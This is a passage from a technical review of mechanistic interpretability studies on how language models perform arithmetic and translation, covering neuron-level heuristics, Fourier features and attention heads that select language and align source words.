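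The same problem affects their explanation of why GPT-NeoX-20B gets at most 12% of sums with three numbers right. In 62% of those prompts the lens showed one number or none, which they take as a sign of insufficient delivery. But at least two numbers were visible in the other 38%, and the model must have failed on most of those prompts too. Missing operators might explain some of the failures, but the lens could also have failed to detect operators that were there.

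A fairer test would compare one model with itself, and the last two rows of Stolfo and colleagues' table come close to that. Fine-tuning raised Pythia 2.8B's accuracy on three-number problems from 0.9% to 39.7%, and the late-MLP share of the effect rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. Size and architecture stayed the same, so they cannot explain the change. Still, the training altered the whole model, and the increase in the share might be a by-product of better arithmetic. The share also roughly doubled for pairs with the same answer, so the late blocks did not become more specialised in carrying results.

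Skill and clean separation also don't always go together within a model. In *All for One*, multiplication is Pythia-6.9B's worst operation, with 13.1% correct, but the reduced version preserves it best, at 78.0%. This is a weak counterexample, because the few products that Pythia gets right are probably easy ones, such as multiples of 1 or 10. To establish causation, researchers would need to change the division of labour during training and see whether accuracy changes too.

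### Longer answers and written reasoning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from sums whose answer is a single token. Mamidanna and colleagues needed a tokenizer that gives each number its own token, which rules out the Qwen and Gemma models because they split numbers into digits. When an answer takes several tokens, the model runs again for each one, and each new token can attend to the original numbers and the digits already written. Yan warns that the boundary near layer 16 may move or become less sharp in that case.

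The difference is greater when a model reasons in writing. Once it has written "25 + 7 = 32", later steps can read the 32 from the text, so attention carries results as well as the original numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) explores this on 32 word problems by patching the outputs of attention heads into runs in which the model answers without written steps. Patching a set of heads raised the probability of the answer from 8.1% to 74.5% in one subtraction problem, but only from 16.4% to 19.6% in one multiplication problem. The study patches only heads, so it can't show how much of the calculation MLP blocks still do between written steps.

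## Neuron-level studies of how MLPs produce a sum

Patching whole MLP blocks shows roughly where Llama-3-8B adds two numbers but not how. Each block has over 14,000 neurons, and Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined them one at a time in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They concluded that many neurons each apply a crude rule, and that the model's answer is the number that the rules together most strongly promote. They call this a bag of heuristics and distinguish it from following a general procedure, such as column addition, and from memorising each sum.

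### Finding and classifying the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues used bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300, and kept only those that the model got right. They could decode the answer with probes only at the last token, and only from layer 16 on. They therefore patched individual neurons in the later MLP blocks at that token and ranked them by their effect on the answer. About 45% of the top neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the researchers analysed the four operations separately.

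The model kept most of its performance when the researchers preserved only the 200 highest-ranked neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and set the other neurons in those layers to their averages. But the measure is lenient. It divides the logit of the right answer by the highest logit of any token, then rescales so that the intact model scores 1. If the right answer has a logit of 14.5 and a wrong one has 15, the model answers incorrectly but the ratio is still 0.97.

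To find out what each neuron responds to, they recorded its activation for every pair of numbers. They also applied the logit lens to the vector that the neuron adds, to see which answers it favours. From these observations they drew up five types of heuristic:

- Ranges: one of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval such as 240 to 270.
- Remainders: a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
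- Digit patterns: a number or the result has a certain digit in a certain place, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- Equal operands: the two numbers are the same.
- Multiple results (division only): the result is one of two to four unrelated numbers.

A neuron got a rule's label if there was at least 60% overlap between the problems that activated it most and the problems the rule covers. For rules about results, the researchers also took into account how strongly the neuron's output favoured the right answer. This procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. The 91% figure is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers derived the types by looking at such neurons and one neuron can have several labels.

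### One sum: 127 + 137

The table shows how such neurons could produce 264. The first two are examples that Nikankin and colleagues published for Llama-3-8B, and *Modular Arithmetic* describes the third, in the same model. The fourth represents a common type. The amounts each neuron adds to the logits are invented, but they follow the published patterns for the first two: neuron 9208 most strongly promotes numbers from 250 to 259, and neuron 2919 promotes numbers such as 164, 464 and 263.

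| Neuron | Condition that the sum meets | 264 | 254 | 164 | 263 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, neuron 9208 | Result is between 240 and 270 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Layer 31, neuron 2919 | Result ends in 64 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Layer 19, neuron 136 | Result is even | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A remainder neuron | Result leaves 4 after division by 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

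None of the four neurons scores 264 above every other number, but 264 has the highest total score. In the real model, many more neurons contribute.

Some neurons help only indirectly. Neuron 1463 in layer 17 is active when a number in the problem ends in 2 or 7, as both do here. Its output mostly favours numbers ending in 2, which would be wrong for this sum. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that later neurons use such outputs as information. Here, both numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so their sum must leave a remainder of 4, which the remainder neuron in the table responds to.

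### Knocking the heuristics out

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by zeroing all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. If the even-number neurons matter because of their rule, removing them should mainly hurt problems with even numbers. Accuracy on the problems a heuristic covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and usually fell less on other problems. The model still solved most of the affected problems, as expected if several heuristics support each answer. Some neurons also don't respond to every problem their rule covers.

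For a stricter test, they used only the numbers in a problem and its correct result to predict which neurons the model would need. Removing those neurons did far more damage than removing equally many neurons whose heuristics didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the predicted neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. The same was true as far back as step 23,000 of its 143,000 training steps, so the heuristics do not seem to have replaced an earlier method. This test is the best evidence for the account, since arbitrary labels would not predict the damage.

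The intact models also make mistakes. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of additions but 84% of multiplications, and GPT-J solved only 23% of additions without worked examples. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules can't explain the errors. In total, the matching neurons pushed only slightly less towards the correct answer on those problems than on the ones it got right.

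### Separate neurons for each digit

A bag of heuristics suggests little organisation, but *Modular Arithmetic* found some. In this account, different groups of MLP neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. The study scored each neuron $i$ for each digit position $d$ by

$$F_{i,d} = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\mu_{i,c} - \mu_i)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_{i,c}^2}$$

where $c$ is a pair of digits in that position, such as 7 and 1 in the units of 347 + 231. There are $n_c$ problems with that pair, $\mu_{i,c}$ and $\sigma_{i,c}^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on them, and $\mu_i$ is its overall mean. A neuron scores highly if its activation depends on the digits in one position and varies little with anything else.

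The researchers then swapped one group's activations between problems. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. Replacing the units neurons' activations in the first problem with those from the second should change the answer to 573. The table gives the share of additions in which the model's answer changed to exactly the predicted number.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
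| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are well above what unrelated neurons should produce, but they fall far short of complete control of a digit. In Llama-3-8B, the units swap lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points but raised that of the predicted answer by only 31. Other mixtures of the two answers' digits gained about 18 points, and the remaining 30 or so went to numbers that don't combine those digits. So the swap often damages the calculation instead of just replacing a digit.

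The groups are also large. In Llama-3-8B, they together contained an average of 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed 1.5%. The two studies selected neurons differently, and a neuron can score highly here by responding reliably to a digit, even if it has little effect on the answer.

*Modular Arithmetic* proposes that heuristics may be fragments of digit-by-digit processing. In a small sample, neurons for even results belonged to the units group, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. But a neuron for results between 240 and 270 doesn't fit a single group, because it depends on the hundreds and tens together.

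Carrying is a further problem for the idea that the model does column addition. The main experiments used only problems without carries. In a separate test, the researchers took units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries a 1, and put them into 347 + 231 = 578. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, which includes the carry, so the units neurons seem to supply the digit but not the carry. The study doesn't identify what handles carries.

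The digit groups also depend on how a model writes numbers. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. When it was about to write the hundreds digit, it had a large hundreds group, a smaller tens group that soon disappeared, and no units group.

### Symbols, word problems and code

Both accounts are based on bare sums. In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues found that word problems and Python code share neurons with bare sums in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. They ranked the late MLP neurons separately for each format and took those that ranked highly in all three formats. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined further down the ranking, which suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons and that other neurons are specific to one format.

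Keeping only the shared neurons in the late MLP blocks, roughly 100 to 500 per layer, preserved nearly all performance on addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing the shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. However, the researchers left attention and the early layers intact and used the same lenient logit ratio as Nikankin and colleagues.

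They also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one repaired over 97% of additions and subtractions, with about 50 neurons per layer. It repaired 80 to 85% of multiplications. It also repaired about 90% of divisions when the activations came from word problems, but was less reliable when they came from code. Copying random neurons' activations repaired almost nothing.

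Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from a different circuit. This is plausible, but as with any denoising test, patching this late in the model can hide an earlier mistake, such as attention failing to deliver the right operation.

These models reuse neurons across formats, but a shared neuron doesn't always do the same thing in each one. In Llama-3-8B, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats. This share was highest for addition (53.9%) and lowest for multiplication (20.1%). The average overlap between the types found in any two formats was much higher, though, at 0.75, where 1 means identical.

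### Size in MLPs, remainders in attention

Some evidence suggests that attention does part of the calculation, which the heuristics account attributes to MLPs. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, conclude that MLPs mainly compute the approximate size of the answer, while attention mainly computes its remainders, such as whether it is even. They studied GPT-2 XL after fine-tuning it on sums of numbers up to 260, which brought its accuracy to 99.74%.

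"Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition" converts the output of each attention layer and MLP block into logits for the numbers from 0 to 520, then breaks these logits down into waves, the Fourier features of the title. A wave with a period of 2 can raise the logits of all even numbers, and one with a period of 10 can raise those of all numbers with a certain last digit. A wave with a period of 520 rises and falls only once, so it can only favour a broad range of numbers. For 15 + 93, slow waves favour numbers near 108, and fast waves distinguish 108 from its neighbours.

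Zhou and colleagues then filtered out either the slow waves or the fast ones (those with periods up to about 10) and measured accuracy.

| Outputs filtered | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLP outputs, the model typically got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in the attention outputs, its errors were smaller than 6. This supports the first half of the conclusion well, since the sum's approximate size depends on the MLPs and hardly at all on the slow waves in the attention outputs.

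The evidence on remainders is more mixed. Removing fast waves from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than two points, but removing them from the MLPs after removing them from attention lowers it by another 51. MLPs therefore contribute to remainders too, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, but attention can largely compensate when only the MLPs' fast waves are removed.

The filter also doesn't distinguish the remainders of the answer from those of the operands. GPT-2 XL's stored representations of numbers contain waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, so heads that only pass along 15 and 93 may carry fast waves too. Removing these could make the last digit wrong even if MLPs did all the adding. Zhou and colleagues found that the output of one attention layer, layer 40 of 48, favoured numbers with the same last digit as 108. But this late in the model, attention might be repeating a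 result that earlier MLPs had written.

Later work on other models confirms the waves but gives MLPs most of the work on remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent a number $a$ roughly as

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

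with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where $C$ is a matrix that places these nine values in the residual stream. In GPT-J, once attention has delivered the helices for the two numbers, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into logits. That helix includes both size and remainders. A few heads help to build it or write the answer directly, so attention isn't limited to delivery, but its part in the calculation is small.

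Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced remainders to particular MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked a question such as which month is six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the intermediate result into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model uses the same 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP block, about 0.2% of the block, for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition.

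These neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron in the period-2 group responds when the sum is odd and another when both numbers are even, and they push the output in opposite directions. Zeroing all 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing the rest of the block cut it only to 86%. The other layers stayed intact in both tests, so the 28 neurons do not perform the whole addition on their own.

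Feucht and colleagues also show how such a neuron can combine two numbers. Each neuron in Llama's MLP blocks multiplies two readings of the residual stream. For questions about months or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one number from each reading. Just before the block, the researchers could change either number separately and get the expected answer over 95% of the time, but after the block they could no longer do this cleanly. For plain addition, the success rate before the block was only about 60%, so some of the combining may happen earlier.

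*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also reports that single MLP neurons in layer 21 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct track the last digit of a sum and whether the sum is even. Together, these studies contradict a general rule that attention computes remainders. The fine-tuned GPT-2 XL may still work differently.

### Heads that switch on the answer neurons

Yu and Ananiadou (2024) give attention a different role in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*. They zeroed each of Llama-7B's 1,024 attention heads in turn and found that zeroing 976 of them had little effect. Zeroing head 22 in layer 17 cut accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8% to 42.9%, but cut accuracy on division by only three points. Zeroing head 19 in layer 14 cut accuracy on division from 51.4% to 13.8%. Yu and Ananiadou infer that these heads store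 memorised facts such as 3 + 5 = 8, because the damage was similar for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, and for sums with and without a carry.

But losing a head that only delivers an operand would do the same damage, as in Llama-3-8B. Nikankin and colleagues tested this possibility in that model for one head that copies the operator and two that deliver the numbers (head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16). Performance didn't change when they stopped earlier tokens from passing information to the token that each head copies, so the heads deliver only that token. They also found that some heads matter for only some operations, so a head that matters more for division doesn't necessarily store division facts.

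The main method of the paper, comparative neuron analysis, actually points back to MLPs. It scores a neuron by how much its output raises the log probability of the answer $w$:

$$\text{importance} = \log p(w \mid x + m v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream before the MLP block adds its output, $m$ is the neuron's activation and $v$ is the vector the neuron adds. Yu and Ananiadou compared the scores with and without head 22. For "3+5=", the neurons whose scores fell most were in late MLP blocks, and their outputs favoured "8" and words for eight in several languages. The most important neuron's activation fell from 6.21 to 0.95.

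Across one-digit additions and subtractions, zeroing the top 99 neurons for each problem left the model with no correct answers. Zeroing all the other neurons in the late MLP blocks reduced accuracy by only 3.9%. The first result is partly circular, because the method selects neurons that promote the correct answer to each problem. Still, the experiments show that the head affects the answer largely by activating MLP neurons, whether it supplies an operand or something closer to the result.

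The same analysis helps explain why training attention can improve arithmetic. Yu and Ananiadou trained 32 versions of the model, each with LoRA in one attention layer. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Accuracy rose from 63% to around 90% with LoRA in any of layers 1 to 9, and the gains shrank from layer 10 onwards. LoRA in those early layers raised the activations of the top MLP neurons by 42 to 59% on average, compared with 2 to 28% for layers 17 to 30. Part of the improvement came from the model learning to give negative answers, which it had handled badly.

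Yu and Ananiadou also used their rankings to prune the model. They kept the 500 most important neurons for each one-digit problem and removed all others from layers 17 to 31, which left 5% of the neurons in those layers. After LoRA training in layer 9, the pruned model solved 82.3% of two-digit problems, compared with 89.3% for an unpruned model with the same training. A model that kept the same number of randomly chosen neurons solved only 17.1%. The ranking therefore identifies neurons needed for arithmetic. Because the earlier MLP blocks were left intact, the method removed about 45% of the model's MLP neurons overall.

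## Intervention studies that trace translation through a model

Translating a sentence requires attention to fetch tokens many times, whereas adding two numbers requires it to bring a few tokens to the end of the prompt only once. A model that translates "The black cat sleeps" into "Le chat noir dort" writes one token at a time and needs a different part of the English sentence for each. After "Le" it needs "cat", after "chat" it needs "black", and after "noir" it needs "sleeps". Only attention can fetch these words. The model also has to infer from the prompt that it should translate, and that it should translate into French.

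Intervention studies can show which attention heads do these jobs and in which layers. They also give some hints about whether heads do more than move information between tokens.

### When a model recognises the task

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, looked for the layer after which a model no longer needs the instructions and examples in its prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B five translated sentences as examples and a new sentence to translate. They blocked all attention to the examples and any instruction, starting at a chosen layer. They measured the translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference version.

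If the block starts in an early layer, the model hardly translates at all. As the starting layer moves up, quality jumps to nearly normal within a few layers, then levels off around layer 16 of 32 for English to French and around layer 13 for French to English. By that depth, the positions the model can still access must contain the information that the task is translation. The depth varies between models, and GPT-Neo needs the examples until about layer 25 of 32. The number of examples makes little difference in the two models where the researchers varied it. An engineer could therefore stop processing the examples halfway through Llama, saving about 45% of the computation for a five-example prompt.

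When Sia and colleagues also blocked attention to the source sentence, translation quality began to recover only when the block started at a much later layer, and it often levelled off just a few layers before the end. In an earlier version of the study, they blocked the whole input in LLaMA-7B, and quality never returned to its normal level, however late the block began.

This is very different from Llama-3-8B's sums, where the last token needs access to the numbers in only two layers. The contrast is probably the best evidence that translation relies on attention more than arithmetic does. But the comparison isn't controlled, because a sentence contains far more information than "25 + 7 =". Llama also failed on word problems when the last token's access was limited to two layers. Translating a single word might need much less attention to the source than translating a sentence does.

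Sia and colleagues also trained an on/off gate for every head in GPT-Neo and BLOOM to see how many heads were unnecessary for translation. Only about 10% were, whereas other researchers have removed up to 90% of the heads from models built solely for translation. Sia and colleagues concluded that general language models have no small set of specialised translation heads. More recent studies report such sets, but the findings are compatible because a model can fail without a certain 1% of its heads and still need most of the others.

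### Heads that find the next source word

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) was the first paper to describe a translating head, which was in layer 7 of a 40-layer model. On random tokens, it acted as an ordinary induction head and copied the earlier sequence token by token. On a text in English, French and German, the same head attended to the word in the earlier language that came next in meaning, jumping back and forth where the word order differed. It did not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, so later layers presumably help produce the translation.

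Copying token by token is a poor way to translate, since a word can be one token in one language and three in another. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models have a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words. To find these heads, they used prompts that repeat a passage and stop after the first token of a word such as "waxwing" (tokens "w", "ax" and "wing"). They patched each head's output at the position just before "w" and checked whether the model became more likely to predict "ax" after "w". A head with this effect seems to carry the whole word. Such heads tend to attend to the last token of a word, while token-copying heads attend to the next token.

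Feucht and colleagues then gave Llama-2-7B lists of ten foreign words, each followed by the start of a list of English translations. Mean-ablating the word-level heads damaged translation but not copying. Ablating the token-level heads damaged the copying of nonsense tokens but not translation. The model could still copy real English words after either ablation, because either kind of head is enough for that task. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear. The word-level heads are not specific to translation, since the model also needed them to give synonyms and antonyms. They seem to supply a word's meaning, while something else determines how the model uses it.

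Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, studied the same kind of delivery in full sentences. They scored each head $h$ by how often its attention falls on the right source token:

$$\text{TS}_h = \frac{g_h}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens in the translation that have a counterpart in the source, and $g_h$ is the number of times the head gives its highest attention weight to that counterpart. If 20 French tokens have an English counterpart and a head attends most to the correct one for 5 of them, it scores 0.25. The score is computed from attention patterns without any intervention, so it shows where a head attends but not whether the model uses the result.

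Liu and colleagues therefore also removed heads, and found that translation quality dropped sharply without the high-scoring ones but barely changed without others. The following details come from a third-party summary of *Token Alignment Heads*. A head counts as an alignment head if it scores above 0.1, so it can miss nearly nine times out of ten. Even so, fewer than 8% of heads qualify in any of the models, and only about 3% do in Mistral-7B. Most are in the middle layers. The top 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B are largely the same across language pairs. Masking the top heads lowered BLEU by 17 points or more in some cases.

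According to the same summary, after Llama-3.1-8B lost its top 30 alignment heads, it copied the English sentence word for word instead of translating it. Copying also requires access to the source, so the model still had access to the English text. It had lost the heads that connect a source word with its translation, while the heads for verbatim copying still worked. This fits the two routes of Feucht and colleagues well.

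The heads are only partly specific to translation. Liu and colleagues report that removing them harms translation more than other multilingual tasks, though the effect on those tasks varies. According to the summary's figures, scores on some multilingual question-answering and sentence-completion tests fell by up to about 10 points, while scores on tests of inference between sentences hardly changed.

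They also tracked the heads as a new model trained. About 8% of heads qualified after the first 8,000 steps, when translation quality was rising fastest, but only 2.6% did at the end. Many heads apparently acquire the pattern early and later lose it.

Alignment is visible only in individual heads. *Salute the Classic* (2024) averaged the attention weights of a Llama 2 translation model over all 32 layers and found that every word of the translation attended mostly to the same source token, the German "in". *AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) selected the eight best-scoring heads for each language pair in Gemma-4 E4B and used them for live speech translation. The system drafts a few words ahead, then discards the draft from the point where these heads attend to a source word that the speaker hasn't finished. It beat the baseline for German and Italian, but results for Chinese were mixed.

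So the signal is good enough to build on, at least in that model. But while the model was drafting, the eight heads gave only about 17% of their attention to the source sentence and 81% to other parts of the prompt, including the translation so far. Either these heads do more than find the right source word, or they use only a small part of their attention to find it.

### Heads that set the language and the task

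A translating model also has to process the instruction, which tells it the target language. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for all the components that matter for translating single words, but their method mostly finds the ones that process the instruction. Their prompts give a word, such as "cloud" in English, then the name of another language, and the model fills in the translation. The corrupted prompt keeps "cloud" but replaces the name of the language with a word such as "Nothing". Using path patching, they replaced each head's output with its output on the corrupted prompt and measured the percentage change in the logit of the right answer.

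In Llama-2-7B, fewer than 5% of heads changed that logit by more than 1%. They lie mainly in layers 12 to 20 and in the last two. More than 70% of them are the same for a language pair in both directions, such as Chinese to English and English to Chinese. Zhang and colleagues sorted them by the tokens they draw on:

- Source heads attend to the word to be translated.
- Indicator heads attend to the names of the languages and to punctuation such as the colon.
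- Positional heads attend mostly to neighbouring tokens.

Mean-ablating the important heads one after another greatly reduced English-to-Chinese translation accuracy, while removing random heads changed it by no more than 2%. Additional training on plain text changed which heads were important, but fine-tuning on translations hardly did.

The choice of corrupted prompt limits what these results show. A head that only brings over "cloud" would have roughly the same output in both prompts, so patching it would show no effect. Patching instead identifies heads whose output depends on the request to translate. Some of them attend to the source word, but the test can't measure how much of the word's meaning they carry.

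Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, separated the jobs on purpose, and did so for whole sentences. Their clean prompt has five sentences with translations, no instruction, and a sixth sentence to translate. They corrupted it in two ways:

1. To find language heads, they replaced the five translations with correct translations into various other languages. The examples still show that the task is translation, but not into which language.
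2. To find what they call translation heads, they replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the right language. The examples still show which language to write, but not that the answer should mean the same as the question. "Equivalence heads" is a clearer name, as the other studies also look for translation heads.

They then put a head's average output from clean prompts into the corrupted run, at the point in the translation where the predictions from clean and corrupted prompts differed most, and measured the rise in the log probability of the right token. The study covered 20 directions, from English into ten languages and back, in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

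Only five to ten heads per model stood out for each job, less than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same in all 20 translation directions. The two groups were mostly separate. The lists of the top 5% of heads for each job had 13% of their combined heads in common, so about 23% of each list also appeared in the other, compared with 5% expected by chance.

To test whether the heads are sufficient, Lasnier and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B a sentence with no examples or instruction. At every step, they added the average outputs of 1% of the heads from each group to the residual stream. The model then translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. Adding the outputs of only one group did not work. The vectors from the equivalence heads also worked when they came from a different language pair, except in cases involving Wolof, which the model knows poorly. The vectors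 from the language heads matched only when the target language was the same, and the logit lens mapped them to tokens such as "French" and "Québec".

Zeroing the heads showed that they are necessary too, but the damage depended on the direction of translation. From English into other languages, losing 1% of the language heads ruined the translations, because the model switched between languages within a sentence. Losing the equivalence heads caused a slower decline, in which the model repeated source text and translated poorly. When translating into English, the model kept writing in English whichever heads the researchers removed, and losing the equivalence heads did more harm than losing the language heads. This is probably because English is the model's default language, so it needs no heads to select it. *Focusing on Language* also found language-specific heads in three other models,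 using a faster gradient-based score.

The steering vectors are averages over many prompts, so they contain nothing about the particular sentence that the model is translating. They can steer the model to produce a French sentence with the same meaning as the source, but they can't supply that meaning. Other heads have to bring it over from the source. Lasnier and colleagues and Liu and colleagues looked for different kinds of heads, both of which a model needs to translate. This explains why Lasnier and colleagues found no overlap between their heads and Liu and colleagues' alignment heads in a small Qwen model.

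The overlap with single-word translation is larger. Four of the top five heads that Zhang and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B are language heads by the newer method, as expected from prompts that differ in the name of the language. But the head they ranked first, head 8 in layer 31, had almost no effect in the newer test. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues used the raw logit of the right word, which also rises when a component raises every logit, whereas a log probability rises only if the right word gains on the others.

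### Whether meaning passes through shared features

If the same heads serve nearly all languages, models may translate by turning the source into a representation that doesn't depend on the language and then writing from it. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, tested this idea in three ways. (An interlingua is an intermediate language between source and target.)

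The first test uses no interventions. If each language has its own route into and out of a shared representation, translation quality should depend on how good the model is at each language separately. Brinton and colleagues predicted the BLEU score $t_{ST}$ for source $S$ and target $T$ from scores $l_S$ and $l_T$ on a general-knowledge quiz in each language:

$$t_{ST} = \beta_S\, l_S + \beta_T\, l_T + \beta_0$$

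For Llama-3.1-8B, this explained 73.9% of the variance. Adding a term for the interaction between the two languages raised that only to 74.1%. The result is consistent with the hypothesis but can't establish it, because a model with a separate mechanism for every language pair would give the same result if all the mechanisms worked equally well.

For the second test, they looked for heads that make the right translation more likely when the model has read the matching source sentence instead of another one. They estimated the effects with attribution patching in 56 translation directions. Several controls tested whether the heads respond to translation in particular. In one, the "translation" was a copy of the source in the same language. In another, the target sentence matched neither of the two sources. The average effect of Llama's heads was 3.0 times as large for real translation as in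 the control with no matching source, and 5.2 times as large for the top ten heads. The margin over copying was similar. The copying control is more informative, because any head that carries content should have little effect when neither source matches, even if it isn't specific to translation.

Most of these heads are in layers 13 and 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the most general ones ranked in the top 20 in all 56 translation directions. The test covered only the last position before the translation begins, so it could find heads that gather information from the source sentence there, but not heads that fetch the next word during translation.

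The controls show that the heads selective in this test respond to a match in meaning across languages, but ablations suggest that the model also uses them when no translation is involved. When Brinton and colleagues mean-ablated the top ten heads for each target language, BLEU fell by roughly twice as much as when they removed random heads from the same layers. The same ablation also impaired the model's ability to tell right from wrong answers in the general-knowledge quiz more than random removal did, though it had a smaller effect on judging grammar.

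The third test trained models on Xhosa, a language they handled poorly, using either sentences paired with English translations or unpaired text. The BLEU scores are for translation from Xhosa to English.

| Model | Before training | Unpaired text | Paired sentences | Share of the gain from unpaired text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 | 99% |
| TinyAya-3B | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 | 73% |

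The models apparently already had most of what they needed to translate and mainly lacked knowledge of Xhosa. This result agrees with the transferable vectors of Lasnier and colleagues, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge of Xhosa went into attention or MLPs. Brinton and colleagues do not argue that all translation works this way, and they expect translation-specific mechanisms to exist alongside the shared one.

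Other evidence suggests that the shared representation is closest to English. Zhang and colleagues compared what MLP blocks add to the residual stream with the output vectors for "book" in several languages, while Llama-2-7B translated the word from German or Russian into Chinese. The English word was the closest match in layers 16 to 26, and its similarity declined after that. This similarity doesn't prove that translation depends on the English-like stage.

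### Training only the selected heads

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether training the important heads is enough to improve translation. They compared fine-tuning all 6.7 billion weights of Llama-2-7B on human translations with fine-tuning only the important heads or the same number of random heads. The table shows the BLEU scores.

| Direction | Before | All weights | Selected heads | Random heads |
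|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 15.6 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 16.9 |
| German to English | 24.8 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 32.5 |
| Russian to English | 20.2 | 25.8 | 27.8 | 23.7 |
| English to Chinese | 17.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 26.4 |
| English to German | 13.0 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 22.7 |
| English to Russian | 12.8 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 15.8 |

Training only the selected heads matched or beat full training in nearly every translation direction, at about twice the speed. The choice of heads matters, but training random heads still achieved between 23% and 69% of the same gain. Much of the improvement seems to come from learning to give translations in the expected form, which many parts of the model can do. For Czech and Japanese, training the heads selected for English to Chinese worked about as well as full training.

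Training only the selected heads also preserved general ability. It left the score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, at about 46, while full training lowered it from 45.9 to 42.6 or 40.2, depending on the direction of translation. Training random heads also left the score at about 46, so the benefit comes from changing few weights rather than from finding the right ones. Full training may also have been a weak baseline. It cut Mistral-7B's MMLU score from 62.7 to about 40, which suggests that the training settings were too aggressive for that model.

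The reported numbers are inconsistent in two places. The headline result is for 64 heads, but the main tables list 0.27 billion trained weights, which is the size of 128 heads in this model. A second table in the appendix also gives 27.6 instead of 30.7 for English to Chinese with selected heads. If the lower figure is right, training the selected heads scores only about one point higher than training random ones from English to Chinese, and lower than full training.

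### Heads compared with MLPs

These studies don't show that attention contributes more to translation than MLPs do. Liu and colleagues, Lasnier and colleagues, and Brinton and colleagues intervened only on heads, so they could not have found an important MLP block. Removing a few heads ruins translation, but this isn't evidence that attention contributes more, because removing heads that only deliver numbers also ruins arithmetic.

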